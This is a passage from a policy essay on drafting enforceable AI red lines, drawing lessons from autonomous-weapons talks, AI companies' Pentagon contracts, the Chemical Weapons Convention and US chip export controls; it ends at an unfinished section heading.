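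An older system, Perimeter, shows how much depends on the definition of human control. According to former Soviet officers, it could send launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, though a small crew in a bunker still had to take the final step. Humans arguably stayed in control, since the crew could refuse and the leaders had switched the system on, but one could also argue that the leaders had given up the decision in advance. A drafter would need to settle whether authority granted hours or years earlier counts as human control, and to write separate rules for warning, advice and the transmission of orders.

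Even a precisely worded limit would be hard to enforce. No state will show its launch procedures to a rival, and a state could change its software after an inspector had left. Such a limit works mainly because each state wants to keep control of its own weapons.

### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

Governments have debated autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention, in much more detail. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, has led the talks since 2017.

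*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that support has grown for two tiers of rules on autonomous weapons. The first tier would prohibit those that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), and the second would put conditions on all the others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

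*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the GGE on LAWS, would in its first tier prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The laws of war already forbid all of this. The first tier would therefore settle little by itself, because a state that thinks its weapon is lawful today would also think it lawful under the new rule.

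The second tier contains the setting limits. States should restrict the types of target, the duration of the operation, the area it covers and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own. Suppose a commander sends out an armed drone to look for radar vehicles over four square kilometres of desert, for 30 minutes, with permission to attack twice. The commander can find out beforehand who is likely to be there during that half hour. Nobody could do the same for a drone that searches a province for a week, even if it ran the same software.

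The draft gives no figures for these limits. Without them, each armed force sets its own, though a single time limit would make little sense for both a naval mine and a drone over a city. The draft also uses "should" for these limits, while the first tier uses "prohibited". One measure would restrict the weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, rules out attacks on soldiers as well as civilians.

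Evidence of a violation is weaker than it was for atmospheric tests. A remotely controlled drone and one that chooses its own target can leave the same crater, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. The logs needed to distinguish them belong to the force that launched the attack.

States also disagreed about the human role. According to Bruun and colleagues, most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that existing law already implies a duty to exercise such control and judgement, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance and not as a legal requirement. Both sides could accept the phrase because it leaves open whether the law requires human control and judgement.

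### How the text changed in September 2026

The group's mandate ended in 2026, and its last session was rushed. By the Thursday, with a day and a half left, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had circulated a revised draft. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explains that he removed a whole paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria regretted the loss, saying the paragraph had covered manufacturing and other issues.

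The passage on manufacturing in the December draft had called for states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It was the part of the prohibitions that applied most directly before anyone used a weapon. Without it, the prohibitions look much more like a ban on use.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A few days later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to decide how its people control the weapons. In South Korea, Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that wording on human control and protection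 had been removed. The chair maintained that the agreed text still requires human judgement and control.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, which the group had been unable to do for years. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator's intervention and can cause "loss of life". The December draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated".

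The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new phrase is broader than the chair suggested. Under the old wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. The new phrase might cover a network of sensors and analytical software whose components could change from one attack to the next. Sari adds that the definition refers to what the combination is *capable* of, so equipment could fall within it merely because it might contribute to an attack. That equipment might then need a legal review as part of a weapon.

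The setting limits therefore depend on a capability definition. A ship's gun with both manual and automatic modes can meet that definition even if the crew never uses the automatic one. This is sensible for a rule about testing or legal review, which has to happen before the system is used. A drafter prohibiting an act would need to add that the system was operating autonomously at the time.

The phrase "loss of life", by contrast, could make the limit too narrow. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The December draft added a separate note that non-lethal use does not exclude a system from the definition. A treaty would need the same note, or a state could argue that a weapon built to blind or maim is not covered.

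### The November review conference

According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), more than 70 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft by the end of the group's March 2026 session, up from just over 40 at its start. By November, when the parties to the convention held their review conference in Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

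The convention works by consensus, so opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

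Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The group now has a text to develop and an instrument to aim for, but the states most able to build these weapons accept no new legal duty before the end of 2028, and may not accept one then. States that want a binding rule sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, though probably without the largest military powers.

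ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the organisation's law blog from 3 December, argues for returning to a narrower ban, specifically on autonomous weapons that target people. This rule would name a type of target, which is easier to check than compliance with all the laws of war. An inspector could look at what the software is trained to recognise. The rule would still need to specify whether it covers an attack on a truck with a driver inside.

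### The same limits in Pentagon contracts

While diplomats argued, two AI companies tried to write similar limits into contracts with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February 2026 that these were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement.

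Both exceptions are use bans, but Amodei gave different reasons for them. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values. He said current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. Only the surveillance ban clearly fits the definition of a red line as a ban that holds whatever the benefits.

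The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but it insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out. This mattered for the surveillance exception because, as Amodei pointed out, the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that forbids only illegal surveillance would permit this.

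On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

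OpenAI said its agreement protected much the same red lines. The terms it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but forbid using a model to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The relevant policy, a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later directive could not loosen the limit. That makes the definition more stable, but also preserves whatever the 2023 directive allows.

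OpenAI relied on a limit on deployment setting for extra protection. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI would operate its own safeguards, and security-cleared employees would be involved. This has some advantages over a ban on uses alone. Someone with access can check whether a model is installed on a drone without proving what a commander intended. A drone that depends on a distant data centre is also less useful when an enemy jams its signals.

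But a model in a data centre can choose targets and transmit their coordinates to a drone. The two could count as components "operating together" under the definition of an autonomous weapon that 128 states accepted in September. Running a model in the cloud does not take it outside that definition, and the contract would still need an effective rule about what the model does.

A cloud-only rule does even less to limit surveillance, since anyone analysing millions of records would do so in a data centre. After criticism, OpenAI announced further wording on 2 March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically covers commercially acquired data, which brings it much closer to Anthropic's exception. But because the wording bars only intentional surveillance, showing a breach would again require proving purpose, and the evidence would be in classified systems that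 only the Pentagon and a few cleared OpenAI employees can see.

A company that finds a breach can stop providing the service or go to court. Neither step prevents other suppliers from serving the customer, and the Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within hours.

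## Combining purpose, lists and settings: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes legality depend on purpose, but it gives inspectors something to examine besides a government's stated purpose. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Each promises never "under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The organisers of the *Global Call* use the same phrase to define a red line. The treaty supports this ban with lists of chemicals, limits on quantities and rules about where states may make the most dangerous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections.

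### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons as "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the "types and quantities" of chemicals fit the purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. A precursor is any ingredient that reacts at some stage in making a toxic chemical.

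Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Most bans name what they forbid and leave everything else alone. Here the ban starts by covering every toxic chemical in the world, then lets out the ones that somebody holds for an acceptable reason. There are four groups of permitted purposes:

- peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
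- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The definition applies to a chemical regardless of its origin or how it is made. A molecule that nobody had imagined in 1997, including one that an AI system designs, becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone makes it to poison people. This is the main reason the definition has stayed stable while chemistry has changed so much. The drawback is that the definition, read literally, could also cover a poisoning in a domestic quarrel. In *Bond v. United States*, however, the US Supreme Court refused to read the American law that implements the treaty so broadly.

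Shells and devices specifically designed to spread toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons under the treaty, even when empty. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty prohibits much more than the gas-filled bombs people usually picture.

An AI model that can design nerve agents is not a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it is neither a chemical nor a device for spreading one. But a state that used the model to develop a nerve agent for war would break the treaty's ban on development, and a state that knowingly supplied the model for that purpose would probably break its ban on assistance. The treaty therefore already bans using AI to develop chemical weapons, though it sets no limit on AI capabilities.

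### What quantities reveal about chlorine

Chlorine shows how the "types and quantities" condition works. Factories make tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics, medicines and clean water. It was also the first gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people uses 200 litres of water per person each day and adds 2 grams of chlorine to each cubic metre. It needs 40 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 15 tonnes a year, so a waterworks that buys 15 tonnes is buying the expected amount. If it buys 300 tonnes and stores some at an air base, its managers need to explain why, whatever they say they intended. An investigator can measure the quantity and inspect the warehouses without first establishing anyone's intent.

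The type of chemical can indicate its purpose just as clearly. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no industrial use, so a company that holds a tank of it cannot plausibly claim an industrial purpose. Chlorine is widely used in industry, so its purpose has to be judged almost entirely from the quantity, the place and the container.

The condition is much weaker against small attacks. After chlorine killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, investigators found two industrial cylinders. A national account of chlorine purchases would not show that two cylinders were missing. The treaty still made the attack illegal, because whoever dropped the cylinders had turned an ordinary chemical into a weapon.

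### Three lists and their thresholds

Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, to guide where they look first. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and its companion pages on Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other chemical plants set out the thresholds. Except for those in Schedule 1, the thresholds apply to a plant or site over a year.

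| Group | Examples | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | Nearly all production, except in research and medical laboratories that make under 100 g a year | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with some commercial use | BZ (an incapacitating agent); thiodiglycol (used in inks and to make mustard gas) | 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of other toxic chemicals, 1 tonne of precursors | 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes |
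| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many pesticides and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The lists guide inspections but do not define what the treaty bans. Chlorine appears on none of them, and it falls outside the table's last row because it contains no carbon and so is not an organic chemical. A chlorine plant therefore has nothing to declare under these rules, yet filling a single bomb with its chlorine would violate the treaty. Phosgene is listed, but a company may make 10,000 tonnes of it for plastics if it declares the production and accepts inspectors.

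Schedule 1 is a partial exception, because listing a chemical there also restricts what a state may do with it. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility. Its reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres each, and the equipment must not be set up for continuous production. These are limits on the setting, and an inspector can check them by examining the equipment. They also slow cheating, because a state that wanted a battlefield stockpile would first have to build a different plant.

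Although the threshold for laboratories is only 100 grams, that amount of the nerve agent VX contains 10,000 lethal doses, based on the common estimate that 10 milligrams on the skin can kill an adult. The threshold is low enough to constrain armies, which need tonnes, but it is of little use against assassins.

The treaty also limits the burden on industry. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, so inspectors see at most 2% of them each year. Companies might not have accepted the treaty without such a limit, but it favours countries with large chemical industries.

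The Convention's trade rules give governments a reason to join. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members, so manufacturers in a country that stays out cannot buy these chemicals from members or sell to them. The IDAIS scientists proposed a similar incentive, making access to global markets depend on AI safety rules.

### Tear gas in the street and in the trench

A riot control agent, such as tear gas, is an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates or disables people but soon wears off. Police may use it to disperse a crowd, but each state promises in Article I not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Whether using the same chemical is lawful can therefore depend on the setting.

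The Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, even though soldiers may shoot each other. One reason is that troops under a cloud of gas cannot tell what it contains and may reply with something worse. Armies have also used tear gas to drive people out of cover and shoot them.

The treaty doesn't define "method of warfare", and governments disagree about borderline cases. The United States still claims a right to use tear gas in some defensive situations during war, such as rescuing the crew of a downed aircraft. Such a mission is both a rescue and a military operation.

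A similar rule for AI would have to address the problem that letting police use a product keeps its factories open and its supply chain available to the army. The EU's AI Act does the opposite for live face recognition, restricting police use but exempting systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Adding the Novichok agents

In March 2018 attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. No Novichok was on the schedules at the time. The general purpose criterion still made the attack illegal, but states did not have to declare laboratory stocks of Novichoks as they did stocks of sarin.

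Article XV, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, gives states two ways to change the text. To amend the treaty, a majority of all members must vote in favour and none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Changes to the chemical lists follow a simpler procedure and don't need ratification. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, and the Executive Council, a body of 41 states, makes a recommendation. If any member state objects to the recommendation, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

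The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia, which denied any part in the poisoning, made its own proposal, which led to the listing of one more Novichok and a group of carbamate nerve agents. The conference adopted both changes by consensus on 27 November 2019. This was the first time members had updated the lists, the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) reported. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research, 600 days after the first proposal.

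Ten weeks later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the schedules. The general purpose criterion already covered it, whereas a ban on listed chemicals alone would not have, even though the new entries included whole families defined by their chemical structure.

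### Aerosols and the police exemption

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, to put everyone to sleep. The aerosol left 129 hostages dead, according to a US statement that Lokmat Times quoted. Such chemicals act on the central nervous system and are not riot control agents, but the treaty lists "law enforcement" as a permitted purpose without defining it. A government could therefore say it was developing these aerosols for its police. The United States suspected some countries of using that explanation to hide work on weapons.

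Fifty-two states sponsored a decision to close the gap, and the conference adopted it on 1 December 2021. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records the members' understanding that spraying such chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The organisation's scientific advisers provided the reasoning. A doctor can adjust the dose for each patient, but a cloud spreads unevenly and people react to it differently. Police want everyone in a room to collapse quickly, and a dose high enough to do that may kill the weakest people there.

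The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 85 votes in favour, 10 against (including Russia, China and Iran) and 33 abstentions. Since abstentions do not count, the decision needed 64 of the 95 votes cast and passed easily. It would have failed as an amendment, both because ten states opposed it and because 85 is less than a majority of the 193 states parties.

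Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision does not name the chemicals it covers. He told TASS that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and other fields. That is a reasonable complaint from anyone who has to train police. But the decision does not affect hospitals or farms, because it combines three conditions: how the chemical acts, how someone delivers it and for what purpose. A list of names would also have encouraged chemists to make substances that were not on it.

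The more serious weakness is that the decision interprets the treaty without changing its text, so states that voted against it can argue that it does not bind them. Shulgin said that the decision contradicts the treaty, while the United States held that the vote had in effect ended the exemption. A court would have to decide how much weight to give an interpretation that most voting members support and several military powers reject.

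The decision also includes a statement that it is based on current science and a request that the scientific advisers keep the subject under review. Members can therefore reconsider if the science changes, but a government that wants these aerosols also has a reason to announce that it has found a safe one.

### What the inspections achieved and missed

OPCW inspectors have verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, after it, Libya and Russia had all missed the final extended deadline of April 2012. Even so, the convention may be the most successful disarmament treaty. Inspectors watched chemicals burn and measured what was left, and nobody could restore the burned chemicals afterwards.

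"Declared" is an important qualification, because Syria did not declare everything. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Sarin was on the strictest list and the ban on using chlorine as a weapon was clear, so better wording would hardly have helped. Syria's government lied, and Russia protected it in the UN Security Council.

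Part of the Syrian failure did come from the treaty's text, which did not expressly give the OPCW the job of naming who had carried out an attack. After Russia vetoed the renewal of a separate UN investigation in 2017, members gave the organisation that job in June 2018, by 82 votes to 24. The vote caused political damage, as CBW Events describes, and members then could not agree on the next budget by consensus.

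The poisonings of Skripal and Navalny broke a clear rule too. They mainly show that inspectors who look for factories will not find a few milligrams of nerve agent in a perfume bottle. Each attack led to a political dispute. In Navalny's case, 45 states put questions to Russia, but according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Russia did not accept that anyone had used a Novichok on its territory.

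In Ukraine, OPCW laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples collected near the front line in 2024 and 2025. The organisation did not say who had used it. Ukraine accuses Russia of thousands of attacks with riot control agents, and the United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that is on Schedule 3. Russia denies the charges and accuses Ukraine in turn. If Russian troops threw tear gas into trenches to force soldiers out, they used it as a "method of warfare" on almost any reading of that term.

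A member that suspects cheating can use Article IX of the treaty to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can negotiate what inspectors see. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. These rules are unusually strong, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might reveal its intelligence sources, find nothing and face a challenge in return, and the first request will look more hostile the longer states go without making one.

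Most of these failures were therefore political, but the police exemption, the missing power to name attackers and the disputed limits of the tear gas rule came from the treaty's wording. Members could fix or narrow the first two by majority vote, and did, because the treaty does not require consensus for every decision.

### What the OPCW says about AI

A working group of the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board spent 2025 studying AI. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations. The group recommends monitoring the technology, contacting companies, training staff and using AI in the organisation's own work. It does not recommend banning any AI system or changing the treaty.

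In its report, the group worries most that AI could reduce the skill and time needed to make a chemical weapon. Some programs plan the steps for making a molecule, and "cloud laboratories" let customers send instructions over the internet to machines that run experiments. Someone who combined the two might never buy an ingredient or handle lab equipment, so the group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give investigators "only a partial picture".

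The group also discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxicity. It produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known weapons. The researchers did not make any of them, so the experiment shows only how easily someone can get a list of candidates, which is still far from a working weapon.

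In response, the group wants national authorities to have a list of signs of misuse. The signs it suggests include unusual query patterns, anonymous access for sensitive work, and rapid testing of new precursors with no clear commercial or research reason. This extends the idea behind "types and quantities" to software, because an investigator would compare what users do with what they say they are doing.

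Such signs would produce many false alarms. Suppose a chemistry platform has 100,000 users, of whom ten want a weapon. If a warning sign flags nine of the ten and 1% of everyone else, investigators get about 1,000 innocent names along with the nine guilty ones. Many of the innocent people would be pesticide chemists, whose molecules resemble nerve agents. Such a sign could justify checking a customer's identity, but not much more.

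The OPCW would also depend on the platforms to share the evidence, since its routine inspections cover declared chemical plants, not software companies. The working group suggests keeping an up-to-date list of vendors and encouraging them to verify users, block dangerous designs and test models before release. These measures are voluntary limits on deployment settings and voluntary capability tests.

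The group acknowledges that the schedules have gaps. Thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current controls, and AI may find ways to make listed agents from unlisted ingredients. The group recommends that the OPCW use AI to find these "blind spots" before others do. The results would need protection, since a list of routes around the schedules would help the people the treaty is meant to stop.

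The report's account of paperwork is also relevant to a register of AI models. About 90 states submit declarations, and nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, some handwritten. A declaration can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type the data in by hand, which makes it hard to notice when one country's declared exports do not match another's imports. An AI treaty could avoid this by adopting a single machine-readable form before the first declaration is due.

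### Where models differ from chemicals

The analogy with AI works best for training. Training a frontier model requires a data centre with many thousands of specialised chips, which is at least as conspicuous as a chemical plant and far less common. Inspectors could count the chips, read the electricity meters and ask the owner what the chips are for. As in the waterworks example, the stated use might not explain the quantity.

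The analogy is much weaker once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy it while the owner keeps the original, and the copy can be copied again. Destroying half a tonne of sarin from a one-tonne stockpile reduces the danger, but deleting half the copies of a model may not. Nobody can confirm that a company has deleted its last copy, although inspectors can confirm that a state has burned its mustard gas.

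It is also harder to assign a purpose to a model than to a chemical. Each tonne of chlorine goes to one customer and ends up in one place, but a single model can help a school, a drug company and a poisoner at the same time, so asking what it is "intended for" produces a list of mostly harmless purposes. A model may also do something nobody intended, as in the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the only comparable problem with chemicals is leakage.

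A drafter could still keep the structure of the criterion and replace the quantities. The rule might cover every AI system able to give serious help with a chemical weapon, except where someone holds it for a permitted purpose and its abilities, access and scale fit that purpose. If a drug company runs a toxicity model on its own servers for 40 named chemists, all three fit. If the company then offers the model to anonymous users worldwide, the access no longer fits, even if its managers only want more customers. An inspector could establish this from account settings and logs without proving that anyone meant harm, but the rule would do nothing about a copy on a private computer.

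Schedules of model types could help inspectors decide where to go first, but members would have to update them faster than the chemical schedules. The Novichok listing took effect 600 days after it was proposed, while Astra went on general release 27 days after OpenAI first warned about it. If states trusted a technical body enough, a treaty could let it add entries immediately and give governments a few months to reverse them.

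## Setting numerical limits that firms will design around: export controls

The United States can change its export lists within days and without asking any other country. Schedules of AI models would need to change about as quickly. U.S. limits on AI chips show what such a list can achieve and how quickly companies adapt to it.

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. It is weaker than a red line because officials may grant the licence, but it comes close to a ban when they apply a "presumption of denial" and refuse nearly every application.

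### Three reasons to require a licence

A *technical specification* triggers the rule when a product performs above some level, whoever buys it, and is the closest match to a capability limit. An *end use* triggers it when the exporter knows what the buyer will do with the product, so an ordinary pump may need a licence if it is going to a nerve agent plant. This works like a use ban. A *buyer or destination* triggers it when the product is going to a listed company or country, which resembles a setting limit.

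Officials can test a chip and look up a buyer's headquarters in a company register. The chip's end use is much harder to prove because it happens after the chip ships.

The American rules on chips for China combine limits on capabilities, uses and deployment settings. Guidance from May 2026, described by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, confirms that an advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country.

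The analogy between chip export controls and AI red lines is loose in one respect, because a chip's specification describes hardware. Someone still has to train a model on the chip and then misuse the model before anyone is harmed.

### Computer limits before AI

Western governments restricted computer exports to communist countries during the Cold War. Since 1996 they have coordinated such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states, including Russia, that sets lists of sensitive goods by consensus. Each state then writes the lists into its own law.

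For years, US export controls measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 American companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so it doubled about every 15 months, to 190,000 by early 2002. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer because it was fast enough for the export rules to apply.

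The law kept the government from revising the limits as quickly as computers improved. From 1997 the president had to wait 180 days after notifying Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to report planned sales to these countries. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops, and set the limit at 0.75. The limit had risen to 29 by 2018.

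In a 1995 study for the American government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart explained when such a threshold makes sense. Below a certain level of performance, so many firms sell computers that nobody can control their sale. At some higher level, computers make important military work possible. A useful threshold has to sit between the two, and that gap may one day close.

This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent red line. The government raised the limit because control had become impractical, but a computer that could help to design a warhead was just as useful for that purpose once it was widely sold. An AI limit that rises with the market would likewise come to permit systems that are as dangerous as when it prohibited them.

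### Four years of chip limits

The modern export controls began on 7 October 2022. Each row below gives the time from the announcement of a limit to the appearance of the product designed around it.

| Date | What the limit measured | Product that answered it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfer speed of 600 GB/s together with a processing score of 4,800 | A800, then H800, both at 400 GB/s | 1 month, then 5 months |
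| October 2023 | A score of 4,800 alone, or a lower score with high density | H20 and RTX 4090 D | Specifications of the H20 leaked within a month; the 4090 D was on sale in 10 weeks |
| December 2024 | Speed of advanced memory sold separately | No redesigned chip; Chinese firms had stockpiled memory | None |
| April 2025 | Memory speed of 1,400 GB/s, among other measures | RTX Pro 6000D, at 1,398 GB/s | 5 months |
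| January 2026 | A score under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 GB/s, to qualify for case-by-case review | H200 and MI325X | Already on sale |
| November 2026 | A combined score of 12 million in data centres serving certain foreign companies | Too early to say | |

All the products are Nvidia's except the MI325X, which comes from its rival AMD.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met two conditions at once, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explained. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also score at least 4,800 for processing. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

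312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's transfer speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials seem to have taken this chip as their example of a dangerous one and set both export limits to fit it.

When a rule covers only products that meet two conditions, a designer will avoid it by failing whichever condition is cheaper to fail. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed but slowed its data transfer to make the A800, which an analyst quoted in The Express Tribune called "a repackaged A100 GPU". AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. The government had warned Nvidia in August that the A100 would need a licence.

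Slow links between chips hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can hide part of the delay by scheduling other calculations while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Tom's Hardware judged the A800 and H800 to be not far behind the full versions.

### Measuring density

The government's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, took a year to respond. Its October 2023 rule dropped the condition on transfer speed, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough on its own to trigger the controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The rule also clarified how to calculate the score, now called total processing performance (TPP), because exporters had pointed out that the old instructions allowed several answers.

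The bureau then added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from replacing each large chip with several small ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 and the same density, so it would still fall in the strictest tier, which covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A quarter of an A100 would escape, with a TPP of 1,248, but a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

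A second tier covered less dense chips, starting at either a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which puts it just below the first threshold on TPP and the second on density. Even a gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, exceeded the main limit, so Nvidia sold a slightly slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D.

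The H20 also exposed a more basic problem with the measure. TPP counts arithmetic, but a model writing text for one user spends much of its time waiting for memory, because the chip has to read roughly the whole model for each token. That gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the model

When a 70-gigabyte model generates text for one user, memory speed limits the H100, which reads 3,350 GB/s, to about 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads 4,000 GB/s and can reach about 57, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. The H100 is still much better for training and for serving many users at once. But models that reason at length had made running models more important, and the rule did not measure memory speed, which mattered most for that.

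In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the memory itself, but not the memory already inside an H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 and AMD's MI308. It told companies about the new limits by letter before publishing any rule. Verdict reports that officials cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that Nvidia expected to write down about $5.5 billion. Three months later the government changed its mind, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to resume AI chip exports to China* (2025) reported that both companies said they would resume sales.

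### A limit that fits the products

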